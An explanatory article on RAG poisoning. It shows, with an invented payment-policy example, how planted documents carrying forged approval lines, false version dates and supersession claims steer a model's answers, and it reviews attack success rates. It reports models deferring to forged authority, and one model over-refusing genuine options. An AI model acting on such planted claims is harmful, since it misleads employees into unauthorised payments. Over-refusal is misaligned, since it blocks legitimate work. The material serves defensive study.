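# Fake approvals and false "newer version" claims in documents that language models retrieve

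## How a planted document reaches a model's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and gives them to a language model together with the question. Companies use it for assistants that answer from internal policies, manuals and old support tickets. Without the fetched text, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and probably doesn't include a company's internal payment rules. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026), a study of how pipeline settings change a system's exposure to attack, describes this knowledge as stored in the model's weights and lists the fact that it goes out of date as one reason to use RAG.

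The document store, or knowledge base, becomes part of the model's input, so anyone who can add a document to it can put text in front of the model. A planted document is one added to change the model's answers, a practice researchers usually call poisoning. Some planted documents contain claims that a senior officer approved them, that they are newer than the other documents, or that they replace the current policy. Most of the difficulty in telling planted documents from honest ones arises because honest documents routinely contain the same claims.

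In an invented example, a company's payment policy, FIN-12 version 3, requires two signatures on any payment above $1,000. An employee asks the company's assistant how many signatures a $6,000 invoice needs, and the right answer is two.

### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into passages of limited length, called chunks. OpenAI's file search tool makes them 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, settled on 128 tokens after tuning their test systems for accuracy. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the system stores the vectors in an index.

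When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage T_i for a question Q as

S(Q, T_i) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same one) and Sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity or the dot product. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Zou and colleagues set k to 5; OpenAI's tool passes on up to 20. Because the comparison works on meaning, a passage can win without sharing vocabulary with the question: OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide has an example in which the best result contains none of the query's words. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search, and a reranker, which is a further model that reorders the hits by relevance.

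The score does not measure a text's truth, age or official status. FIN-12 version 3 and any rival text about payment signatures will get similar scores on the invoice question because they cover the same subject.

In the last step, the system pastes the k passages into a prompt, typically as a list under a heading such as "Context", adds the question, and sends it all to the model. The model receives the wording of the passages, but each file's history (who uploaded it, when, and whether anybody approved it) stays in the database unless a developer copies it into the prompt. LangChain, a popular software library, has a function called *create_stuff_documents_chain* that does this pasting. According to its reference page, the prompt includes each document's text and none of its metadata by default. LlamaIndex, another such library, does include metadata by default, placing it before the document's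 text, and lets developers exclude fields. But the fields that its file loader attaches by default are things like path, name, type, size, and dates of creation and modification, with no field for an approver or for the document that this one replaced.

Chunking can remove even the version and approval history written in the document itself. Version numbers and approval lines usually appear at the top of a policy and the payment limit further down, so if the passages are short, the model may receive the limit without the header.

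An author's name or a date in the prompt is only text, so it can be forged. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* describes an example in Ask Astro, an open-source support assistant for users of the workflow software Apache Airflow. Ask Astro pasted discussion threads into the prompt as unstructured text, each with a title, date and author line in a fixed layout, and nothing reliably marked where one document ended and the next began. A commenter who imitated the layout could therefore forge a whole thread, including the author names. Trusting comments from the vendor's own staff, as developers often suggest, would not prevent this, because the commenter could type the staff names too. The project has since fixed this bug.

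### Two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues showed in *PoisonedRAG* that a planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text scores among the top k passages for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when the text is in its prompt. They built each planted text by joining two parts, one for each condition, and also tested texts with only one part. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a store of Wikipedia passages, a text that only repeated the question always reached the prompt but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. The false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time, although fewer than half of the planted copies were retrieved. On HotpotQA, another question set, the false passage alone succeeded every time because it was similar enough to the question to be retrieved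 without the other part. The same would likely be true of a planted payment policy, since a text about signatures on payments is already similar to a question about them.

*PoisonedRAG* reported a 97% attack success rate on Natural Questions, using five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The result is dated, because the model tested was Google's PaLM 2, which Google has since retired. The system retrieved five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted, and on average 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. The model therefore had almost no genuine text to weigh against the false answer, even though the planted texts were a tiny fraction of the store.

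Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time. They suspect the rate was lower because the model was different. Part of the fall may also come from the scoring, since they used a language model to judge answers and the original study matched strings. Across ten models of that period, the rate ranged from 54% to 76%. When they added more passages with the correct answer to the store, the rate dropped to 11%. A still larger addition reduced it to 3%, although about one in five retrieved passages was still the attacker's.

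*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also reports that existing attacks degrade severely once a system uses realistic chunking and reranking, and Hu and colleagues found that earlier attacks lost a further 40–50% when users phrased the question in a way the attacker hadn't expected. These losses reflect weaknesses in the older attacks, because Hu and colleagues then trained a model to write planted texts that survive both chunking and rephrasing. With one short text per question, their method reached an 88% success rate against a system running Llama3-8b, compared with 54% for the best earlier method, and it lost only 7% when questions were rephrased.

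*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports the measurement closest to the FIN-12 case. Korn planted one document per question, retrieved ten passages, and ran GPT-5-mini on 921 questions whose correct evidence was sure to be among the ten before the attack. The planted document was a plainly written false passage of 80 to 120 words, not tuned for retrieval. Korn also offers it as a stand-in for ordinary corruption, such as outdated documents and conflicting policy versions. The retriever picked up the false passage on about 61.5% of questions. When it did, a plain pipeline (one search, one answer) gave the attacker's answer 52.1% of the time, or 49.3% counting only questions it had answered correctly before the attack. Multiplying 61.5% by 52.1% gives about 32%, close to the 32.8% Korn measured over all questions.

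When an untuned false passage was in the prompt, outnumbered nine to one, the model gave the false answer about half the time. A system in which the model could run several searches of its own did far better, giving the false answer 14.9% of the time on the stricter count. Attackers can also control the first factor, whether the document gets into the prompt, almost completely. A single document written for its question got in nearly 100% of the time.

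Korn's questions come from general knowledge, so the model has often learned the right answer in training and can compare the false passage with it. Training provides no such answer about an invented company's signature rule, so only the other passages in the prompt can contradict the planted text.

### What counts as a successful attack

The percentages above are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. The criterion for this varies between papers. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer as a string of characters. They checked this method against human readers and, for the version of the attack behind the 97% figure, found differences of at most five percentage points.

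The check is less reliable when the prompt contains both genuine and false passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question on 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the same saved answers twice. String matching counted 60 successes. A language model that judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim counted 35 and rated nine more as uncertain. In the case of FIN-12, suppose the assistant replies that version 3 requires two signatures and that another document, which it cannot confirm, gives a limit of $10,000. A search for "$10,000" would count this reply as a successful attack, even though it served the employee well.

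Korn uses a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the response conveys the attacker's answer and does not give the correct one. He also sorts responses into seven categories, including one for hedging, where the response presents both values and commits to neither. An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless you know which rule produced it, and comparing rates from papers with different rules may be meaningless.

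### Who can write to the knowledge base

The attacker in these studies can only add text to the knowledge base, not change the model, the retriever or the employee's question. Zou and colleagues also assume that he cannot read the knowledge base. This is a cautious assumption for Wikipedia attacks, but it is odd for company documents because most employees can open FIN-12 and copy its layout, numbering and tone.

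Many kinds of people can have write access to the sources a model retrieves from. Zou and colleagues list people who edit Wikipedia pages, people who publish websites that a crawler later collects, and insiders at a company. Korn adds shared repositories and upstream data sources. At a company, contractors who can edit the wiki would also have access, as would customers if the assistant indexes support tickets. An outsider with a stolen staff account has the same access as its owner, and any document they plant appears under that employee's name.

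Ask Astro shows how this can happen without obvious carelessness. It indexed the official documentation along with GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and user-submitted code, and Trail of Bits found that it treated community text as being as authoritative as the official manuals. It did skip Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or below, but it had no process for removing a passage after its source disappeared. Someone who knew the schedule could post a false thread just before the system collected new text and delete it soon afterwards. Forum moderators would then find nothing, and the passage would remain in the index.

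Inside a company, the route can be even shorter. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes a demonstration on Microsoft Copilot in which one employee shared a file with a colleague in the same organisation. Copilot indexed the file even though the colleague had never accepted or opened it. When he asked who the next chief executive of Microsoft would be, Copilot answered with the invented name from the file. It also displayed the source and listed the attacker as its author, which could have alerted an attentive reader. This is a single staged case with no success rate, but it shows that the right to share a file can amount to "write access to the knowledge base".

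### False statements and injected instructions

Prompt injection is a different attack that can also reach a model through retrieved documents. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model, which receives instructions and source material in one stream of text, carries it out. The planted documents discussed here contain false statements rather than instructions, and the model is doing what its operator asked when it answers from them.

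Whether injected instructions or false statements work better depends on the test. In *PoisonedRAG*, an injected instruction to give the false answer succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets, compared with 97% for false statements. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4o-mini, 94% for the instruction and 62% for the statements, though their injected texts also reached the prompt more often than those in *PoisonedRAG*. They also tested InstructRAG, a defence that changes how the model works through retrieved text and does not filter documents. It cut the success rate of injection from 94% to 41%, but that of false statements only from 62% to 57%. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since a false statement contains no injected command for a defence to detect. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which tested false documents presented as updates to accepted knowledge, concludes that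 coherent false statements deserve attention alongside explicit injection.

The boundary between an instruction to the model and a claim about a document is not sharp. A policy document might contain the sentence "Staff should disregard version 3 and apply the $10,000 limit." The sentence is addressed to employees, and a real finance department might well write it. In a prompt that also contains version 3, it works as an instruction about which passage to ignore. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove many genuine policies. Because the sentence is addressed to staff and concerns the status of a document, it is best treated as a claim that the document makes about itself, whether true or false.

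### Version 4 and its twin

Now somebody adds a second document, headed "FIN-12 version 4", to the invented company's knowledge base. It falsely claims that the chief financial officer (CFO) has approved it, that it replaces version 3, and that payments need two signatures only above $10,000. If the assistant answers from this document, the employee will send $6,000 on one signature.

| Part of the planted text | Kind of claim | What would make it true |
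| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by the CFO | Authority claim | The CFO approved this text |
| "Version 4", with a later date than version 3 | Recency claim | The company issued it after version 3 |
| Replacement of version 3 | Supersession claim | The company withdrew version 3 in its favour |
| Limit of $10,000 | The false answer itself | The company raised the limit |

An authority claim is a statement in a document that a person or body with standing approved or endorses it. A recency claim is a date or phrase that presents the document as newer than others. A supersession claim is a statement that the document makes another one invalid. Recency and supersession claims are easy to confuse, but they need separate tests because a newer document does not necessarily replace an older one. For example, a travel policy from March does not replace a payment policy from January.

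If the CFO had really raised the limit, the finance department could have withdrawn version 3 and added a genuine version 4 to the knowledge base that was identical to the planted one, character for character. If somebody then forgot to delete version 3, both versions would still be in the index.

If the rest of the prompt is also the same, the model receives identical input in the two cases, so it gives each answer with the same probability in both. Suppose it answers with the $10,000 limit with probability p and the $1,000 limit otherwise. It is wrong with probability p when version 4 is planted and with probability 1 − p when version 4 is genuine. These error rates add up to one for every model, however capable. Training a model to distrust such claims lowers p, but the model then quotes the withdrawn policy more often after real updates. An assistant that reports both limits and declines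 to choose avoids both errors, but it leaves the employee to find out which document is real. To distinguish a planted version 4 from a genuine one, the system needs information from outside the text, such as who submitted the file, taken from a record that the submitter could not write to.

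## Claims of authority and approval

An approval is an act by someone entitled to perform it. When the CFO signs off a new payment limit, the company's rule changes, even if nobody adds it to the policy. The words "Approved by the CFO" at the top of a document are only a claim that this happened. Anyone who can edit the file can type them, but that doesn't give the document the CFO's approval.

A reader may infer from an approval line who wrote the text, who endorses it, whether that person had the power to approve it, and whether the content is true. Some of these inferences can be right while others are wrong. An analyst usually drafts a payment policy, and the CFO only endorses it. If the CFO endorses a limit that only the board can set under the company's rules, the endorsement is real but the old limit still applies. A properly approved document can also contain a mistake, such as an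 extra zero in a limit.

*AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of how well models perceive authority, distinguishes source authority, which a publisher has regardless of what a particular document contains, from entity authority, which comes from attributing a statement to a recognised expert, institution or officeholder. A planted FIN-12 version 4 would have some source authority just by being in the company's knowledge base, and some entity authority because its approval line cites the CFO.

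Approval also works differently for policies than for facts. A physician's endorsement makes a diagnosis more likely but can't make it true, whereas a payment limit is the company's limit because someone with the power to set it did so. If the CFO had that power and really approved $10,000, the assistant should answer $10,000, even if older documents give a different limit. The assistant is therefore right to defer to a genuine approval, but it needs to know whether the approval happened. The wording alone can't establish this, as the planted version 4 and its genuine twin showed. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves more generally that a checker that reads only text can tell such twins apart no better than the statistical distance between them allows.

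### How a source label changes the answer

Models respond to stated authority even when nothing backs it up. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured this in 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and made copies with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. As with FIN-12, the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

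The sources were invented too: government agencies, newspapers, private persons and social media users. The model received two conflicting tables, with or without a source in each heading, and had to pick one of two answers. For tables T_A and T_B, the source preference is

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

where C is the prompt without sources and C′ is the same prompt with a source on each table. P(A) is the probability of answer A after scaling the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one.

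Suppose a model gives a birth date in 1986 a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source. If the table with that date is then attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.80, SP is 0.20. Many models favour a table because of its position, so Schuster and colleagues also ran each pair in the opposite order. If the probability of the same date rises from 0.30 to 0.60 in that order, SP is 0.30, and the average across the two orders is 0.25. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for that date or position.

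All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The preferences were transitive, so a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over private persons also favoured government over private persons. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and sources with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect, which matters here because an approval line usually relies on a person's title.

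These preferences are probably weaker in ordinary use. When Schuster and colleagues removed the mention of sources from the instruction and the "No source available" marker from the tables, almost all models still favoured text from institutions, but less strongly. Labels that named individuals had mixed effects. Most assistants' prompts are likely closer to the version without these cues than to the main one, since they don't mark passages that lack a source.

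A model's answers about credibility are also a poor guide to its behaviour. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Nothing in the prompts showed which table was right, so declining to answer would have been sensible. Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as a third option, and nine of the models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less when the tables had sources. The other four (three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B) gave it 40–56%. Adding the option did not change how 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources.

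### Repetition against credibility

Models can favour a weaker source over a stronger one if its text appears twice, and this repetition matters much more than the number of people behind the text. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from two social media users. Every model now favoured the users' version, and the preference shifted towards it by an average of 33.9 percentage points compared with one table on each side. Showing a single user's table twice shifted it by 30.0 points, even though this added no second source. Listing both users in the heading of one table shifted it by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer.

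A knowledge base can produce this kind of repetition without an attacker. When chunks overlap, the same sentence from a single file can appear twice in the prompt. Repetition can also work against legitimate updates. After a change to FIN-12, an employee handbook, a training page and an old support ticket may all still quote the $1,000 limit.

An instruction to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, using a frozen copy of the original as a teacher. The training loss was

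L = 0.2 · D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

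They trained on newspapers and private persons and tested on governments and social media users, with a prompt that also asked the model to consider credibility. In conflicts between government text and text without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the preference for the government text fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

This remedy would hinder an attacker who relies on copies. It offers little protection against a single planted policy with a false approval line, because the training deliberately preserves the model's response to stated authority. Schuster and colleagues also note that removing duplicates from the store would have worked in their simple setting, though it is harder in a real one.

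Repetition may matter less to newer systems. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, put false pages into the search results of agents that recommend products and services. With Gemini-3-Flash, two or three copies of one institutional page worked about as well as a single copy. But when the pages differed and seemed to come from different kinds of source, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. An attacker who can plant a policy can usually also plant a memo and an FAQ page that agree with it. These results are hard to compare with those of Schuster and colleagues, whose models picked a letter, because these agents wrote full answers from ten results and could search again.

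### Endorsements inside the planted text

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduces AuthChain, an attack that puts the claim of authority in the planted text, whereas Schuster and colleagues put it in a label on the table. A language model first extracts what the question asks for, the entities it mentions and the relations between them. It then drafts a passage that supports the false answer, and further model calls check and revise the draft until it covers every entity and relation. The paper calls the result a chain of evidence. In a separate step, a model chooses an institution suited to the topic and writes an endorsement of the false answer with a recent date. The planted document combines this endorsement with the chain of evidence.

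The experiment planted one document per question and used 100 questions from each of three standard sets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The system retrieved five passages. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3, AuthChain succeeded on 74–90% of questions, compared with 25–69% for the PoisonedRAG method when also limited to one document. The scoring used string matching, so these rates may be too high.

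An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, gives some idea of the endorsement's effect. The table shows the average success rate across the six models, with the share of planted documents that were retrieved in brackets.

| Planted text | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence chain only | 72.5% (99%) | 56.7% (89%) | 61.8% (93%) |
| Endorsement and date only | 77.3% (99%) | 58.0% (68%) | 55.2% (65%) |
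| Both | 87.0% (98%) | 81.5% (91%) | 77.8% (94%) |

On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, about a third of the texts with only an endorsement and date never reached the prompt. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate suggests that those that did succeeded roughly 85% of the time on both sets, compared with about 65% for the evidence chain. This overstates the effect a little if the model sometimes gives the false answer without seeing the document. The endorsement text therefore seems to have been the more persuasive part, though retrieval failures lowered its overall success rate. A planted payment policy probably wouldn't have that retrieval problem.

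A second experiment used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. The researchers replaced the right answer in authentic documents with a wrong one, then tested the altered documents with and without added authority content. When half the documents in the mixed knowledge base were correct, the authority content raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 17.9% to 55.5%. When three quarters were correct, it raised the rate from 2.5% to 46.1% for GPT-4o and from 16.8% to 42.9% for GPT-4.

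These are large effects, but *One Shot Dominance* can't attribute them to the endorsement alone. The authority content always combined an institution's backing with a recent date, so a recency claim could account for part of the gain. It also added professional formatting and new sentences supporting the false answer. Isolating the endorsement would require versions of similar length with only the endorsement, only the date, both, and neither. The tests used public knowledge, and the paper lists private knowledge bases with strict access controls as untested.

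Defences that draw on what the model already knows reduced the damage. AstuteRAG, which compares retrieved text with that knowledge, cut AuthChain's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o from 81% to 23%. FIN-12 would not have that protection.

### From source labels to approval lines

In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, models trusted a government label that the experimenters had placed in the table's heading, much as a retrieval system might attach a metadata field. This doesn't show that a model will trust "Approved by the CFO", because an approval line is part of the text of the document it describes as approved. A careful reader would discount such a line, and a model might too. This difference disappears when a planted document can imitate the system's layout, as in Ask Astro. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a set of experiments on Claude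 Opus 5, tests the wrapper around a claim as a separate variable. This seems the right approach for approval lines as well.

Wording that claims authority still affects newer models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added one sentence to trivia questions attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, this note reversed 45–88% of the answers that the model had got right without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. In all five open-weight models, a hedged note caused the fewest reversals and the "verified" note the most. Both notes named the same wrong answer, so the difference came from the wording.

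Kumar and Chopra also identified one direction in the models' internal activations associated with the source cue and another associated with a user who claims to be an expert. In three open-weight models, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65–80 percentage points, while removing the user direction had a much smaller effect. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to documents.

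Their note still differs from an approval line. It stood outside any document and described the source as verified, which is a stronger claim than saying someone had approved the text. The models also saw no genuine passage that contradicted the note. On the other hand, the note had to overcome answers the models already knew, and a planted FIN-12 would not have to do that.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, come closer, because the authority in their test belongs to the planted document. They studied agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, a model wrote false documents that all supported the same false conclusion but were attributed to institutions of high, medium or low standing. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it as its own. No report did so without the false documents. With three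 of them in the search pool, the average adoption rate across six combinations of agent and model was 61.0% for high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low.

Authority therefore added about 15 percentage points, but a document from a low-status institution still succeeded nearly half the time. The document's style mattered more, with success rates of 61.0% for documents written like research papers and 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research was far more sensitive to the institution's status, with rates of 54%, 46% and 8%. In a planted FIN-12 version 4, the copied template and numbering may influence a model as much as the approval line, though the exact rates for research reports can't be assumed to hold for payment rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the institution behind the document, not who approved it.

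Chen and colleagues tested forged authority on 13 models by replacing the top search result with a page that had fabricated credentials and an institutional appearance. The models recommended the attacker's product in 14.2% of cases on average. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini and 27.3% for Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had resisted Kumar and Chopra's note, recommended the product in 18.2% of cases, so resistance to a bare authority cue may not carry over to a full page. Because the study used clean search results as its baseline, not the same page without the credentials, it is unclear how much of the effect came from authority.

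The low rates may not carry over to company documents either. Chen and colleagues observed that the GPT models searched little and seemed to rely on what they had already learned. When asked about add-on skills for AI agents, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fabricated skill in 17 of 18 cases where three planted sources agreed on it. Models are at least as unfamiliar with a company's internal policies as with a new software add-on.

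An experiment could test approval lines directly by adapting the conditions in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), which include an action with no authorisation claim, one that a supervisor reportedly authorised, and one whose authorisation someone explicitly checked. For FIN-12, the experimenter would keep the planted policy fixed and add nothing, a neutral sentence, an approval line in the text, or the same approval line in a field that the system fills in. The difference in results between the neutral sentence and the approval line in the text would measure the effect of self-asserted approval.

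### When deference is reasonable

Deference to authority often improves answers. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line stating which answer a person of a certain rank preferred. In general, the higher the rank, the more a correct endorsement raised accuracy and the more a wrong one lowered it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a board-certified physician's correct endorsement raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 38.1 percentage points from a baseline of 54.3%, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6.

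With these figures, if the physician is right with probability q, the expected change in accuracy is 38.1q − 35.6(1 − q), which is positive when q is above about 0.48. A real physician's q would probably be higher than that on most exam questions, so a model that follows physicians would be more accurate overall.

The calculation assumes that real physicians wrote the endorsements. Someone planting a document cites an authority to support the false content, and a higher-ranking authority serves them better. A model's deference to authority, which helps when the text is honest, then lets the attacker mislead it.

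The value of an approval line as evidence depends on how much more often it appears on genuine documents than on planted ones. Suppose 90% of genuine policies have one. A sensible attacker will always include it. If planting accounts for 5% of the cases in which a new policy contradicts an old one, then among contradictory policies with an approval line, the share of planted ones is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

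The approval line makes the document very slightly more suspicious. In this example, 94.5% of such documents are genuine, so it may still be reasonable to follow the new policy, but only because planted documents are rare.

Refusing to trust such claims can also lead a model to reject legitimate options. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fabricated skills. But in ten clean cases, which had no planted pages, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight of them it rejected a real software platform or the option of installing a skill for it. An assistant that treated every approval line this way would keep employees from using policies that the CFO really did approve.

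An approval line deserves weight when a false one would be hard to insert or likely to be caught. For example, the line is good evidence if only the finance department can publish to a policy folder and it checks the CFO's decision before publishing. In a wiki that every contractor can edit, the same line at best points to a decision that someone should look up. That person should confirm that the approval covers this exact text, since an attacker can copy a real approval's reference number onto a different document.

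## Claims of being newer

The endorsements in *One Shot Dominance* always came with a recent date. A date is even easier to fake than an approval because it doesn't name anyone who could deny it. It is also harder to interpret, since a document in a knowledge base usually has several dates, which can conflict.

### Four dates for one policy

Anyone who can edit the document can change its printed date. Software updates the file's modification date whenever somebody saves a change, but operating systems generally let the file's owner set it to any value. The ingestion date is when the indexing software added the document to the knowledge base. The software takes this date from its own clock, so a person who can only upload files can influence it only by choosing when to upload. The effective date is when the policy starts to apply. Whoever is in charge of the policy decides it, but it usually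 reaches the model only as a line in the document, which anyone with edit access can change.

Suppose the CFO really does approve version 4 of FIN-12 on 2 March, to take effect on 1 July. Somebody corrects a phone number in version 3 on 20 March, and the IT department rebuilds the index on 5 April. An employee asks about the $6,000 invoice on 15 April.

| Date | Who can set it | Version 3 | Version 4 |
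| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed | Anyone who can edit the text | 10 January 2025 | 2 March 2026 |
| Modification | Anyone who can save the file | 20 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 |
| Ingestion | The indexing software | 5 April 2026 | 5 April 2026 |
| Effective | Whoever has power over the policy | 1 February 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

Version 4 has the later printed date, version 3 has the later modification date, and both have the same ingestion date. The right answer is still two signatures, because version 4 doesn't take effect until July. Even a system that picked the latest effective date would get this wrong unless it ignored future dates.

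Web pages have the same problem. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler that caches a page one day and fetches an older mirror of it the next, so the collection dates put the two versions in the wrong order. Diffbot and Firecrawl, which collect web pages for other software, both supply collection dates.

An ingestion date is hard for an uploader to forge, but preferring the most recently ingested document can still help an attacker, because a newly planted document is often the latest upload on its subject.

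### Invented dates in search results

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone changes how models rank text. They had seven models rerank passages from two public test collections, built for a search competition in 2021 (53 questions) and 2022 (76 questions).

For each question, the model ranked 100 passages supplied by a keyword search. The researchers then placed an invented publication date in front of every passage. The dates rose by one year per rank, from 1 January 1926 for the first passage to 1 January 2025 for the last. The model then ranked this list again in overlapping groups of ten, because the whole list was too long for one prompt. If the dates had outweighed everything else, the new ranking would have been close to the reverse of the old one.

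In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then added a date of 1980 to the passage the model had chosen and 2025 to the other, kept them in the same order, and asked the model to choose again. The table gives the results of both tests, with the 2021 collection before the slash and the 2022 collection after.

| Model | Average rank shift | Largest rank shift | Top ten newer by (years) | Choices reversed (2021 only) |
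| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 / 3.8 | 95 / 85 | 3.24 / 2.97 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 69 / 86 | 1.32 / 1.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 / 2.0 | 70 / 79 | 1.30 / 1.40 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 / 5.3 | 93 / 89 | 3.91 / 4.78 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 / 2.4 | 82 / 83 | 2.80 / 2.18 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5 / 3.7 | 61 / 81 | 2.05 / 2.79 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 / 2.3 | 77 / 87 | 0.82 / 1.46 | 8.9% |

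The larger models in each family moved passages less on average and reversed fewer choices overall. However, the largest shift for Qwen2.5-72B was greater than for the smaller model in its family on both collections. When both passages were highly relevant, Llama 3 70B reversed 29.6% of its choices, compared with 23.7% for the 8B version.

### How large the shift is

A top ten that becomes 4.78 years newer sounds like a strong preference, but the figure depends on how the researchers spaced the dates. A passage with rank r in the first ranking has the year 1925 + r, so

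shift in years = (average first rank of the new top ten) − 5.5

where 5.5 is the average of ranks 1 to 10. Suppose one passage rises from rank 58 to tenth place and pushes out the passage that was there. A passage dated 1983 replaces one dated 1935, and the top-ten mean rises by 48/10 = 4.8 years. The largest average shift in the study is therefore about what one such jump per question would produce. Four passages from ranks 19–22 replacing those at ranks 7–10 would have the same effect. If the dates had been a month apart, either exchange would have made the top ten only 4.8 months newer.

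A complete reversal of the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer and moved passages by 50 places on average. The most susceptible model produced about 5% of that change in years and 11% of that change in places. Ranking in groups of ten may have limited how many passages could climb, so a full reversal may have been impossible. Even so, the shifts were modest and the lists stayed mostly stable.

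Attributing these results to the dates is also problematic. Before the second ranking, the top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered from below was newer than the one it replaced. The measure therefore can't be negative, and it rises whenever the membership of the top ten changes for any reason. Fang and colleagues point out this starting position but still read every value above zero as a preference for newer text. Their significance tests don't solve the problem, because they compare the average with zero, and ordinary instability in the rankings would also produce an average above zero.

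The same objection applies to another of their findings, that the upper part of the list became newer and the lower part older, with a pivot near the middle. They take this as evidence that models treat dates as a signal of relevance. But randomly shuffling the list would give the same pattern, since the average year of each group of ten would move towards that of the whole list.

Fang and colleagues compared dated text only with undated text. They report no control in which the undated passages were ranked a second time, which would have measured how much the list changes between runs without dates. They also report no control with the same date on every passage, or with the dates reversed so that the best passages had the newest dates. If models favour new dates, the top of the list should change less with the dates reversed than in a second undated run.

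The pairwise test is better evidence because it avoids the long list and keeps the two passages in the same order. But it always gives the new date to the passage the model had rejected, so if adding a line of any kind would tip some close decisions, those reversals also count as recency bias. Picking the newer passage also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the assessors had rated both equally relevant.

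In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) swapped date labels in a related task. Six models chose the better of two answers, one labeled 1950 and the other 2025, then chose again with the labels exchanged. Each answer had each label once, so any general disturbance from the added text should largely cancel out. On factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled 2025. On creative writing, the effect ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

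The preference seems to be real, at least for a 75-year gap and for models that are now old. It is also hard to notice from outside, because four of the six models never mentioned the dates when they explained their choices on the factual questions.

### Newer models and written answers

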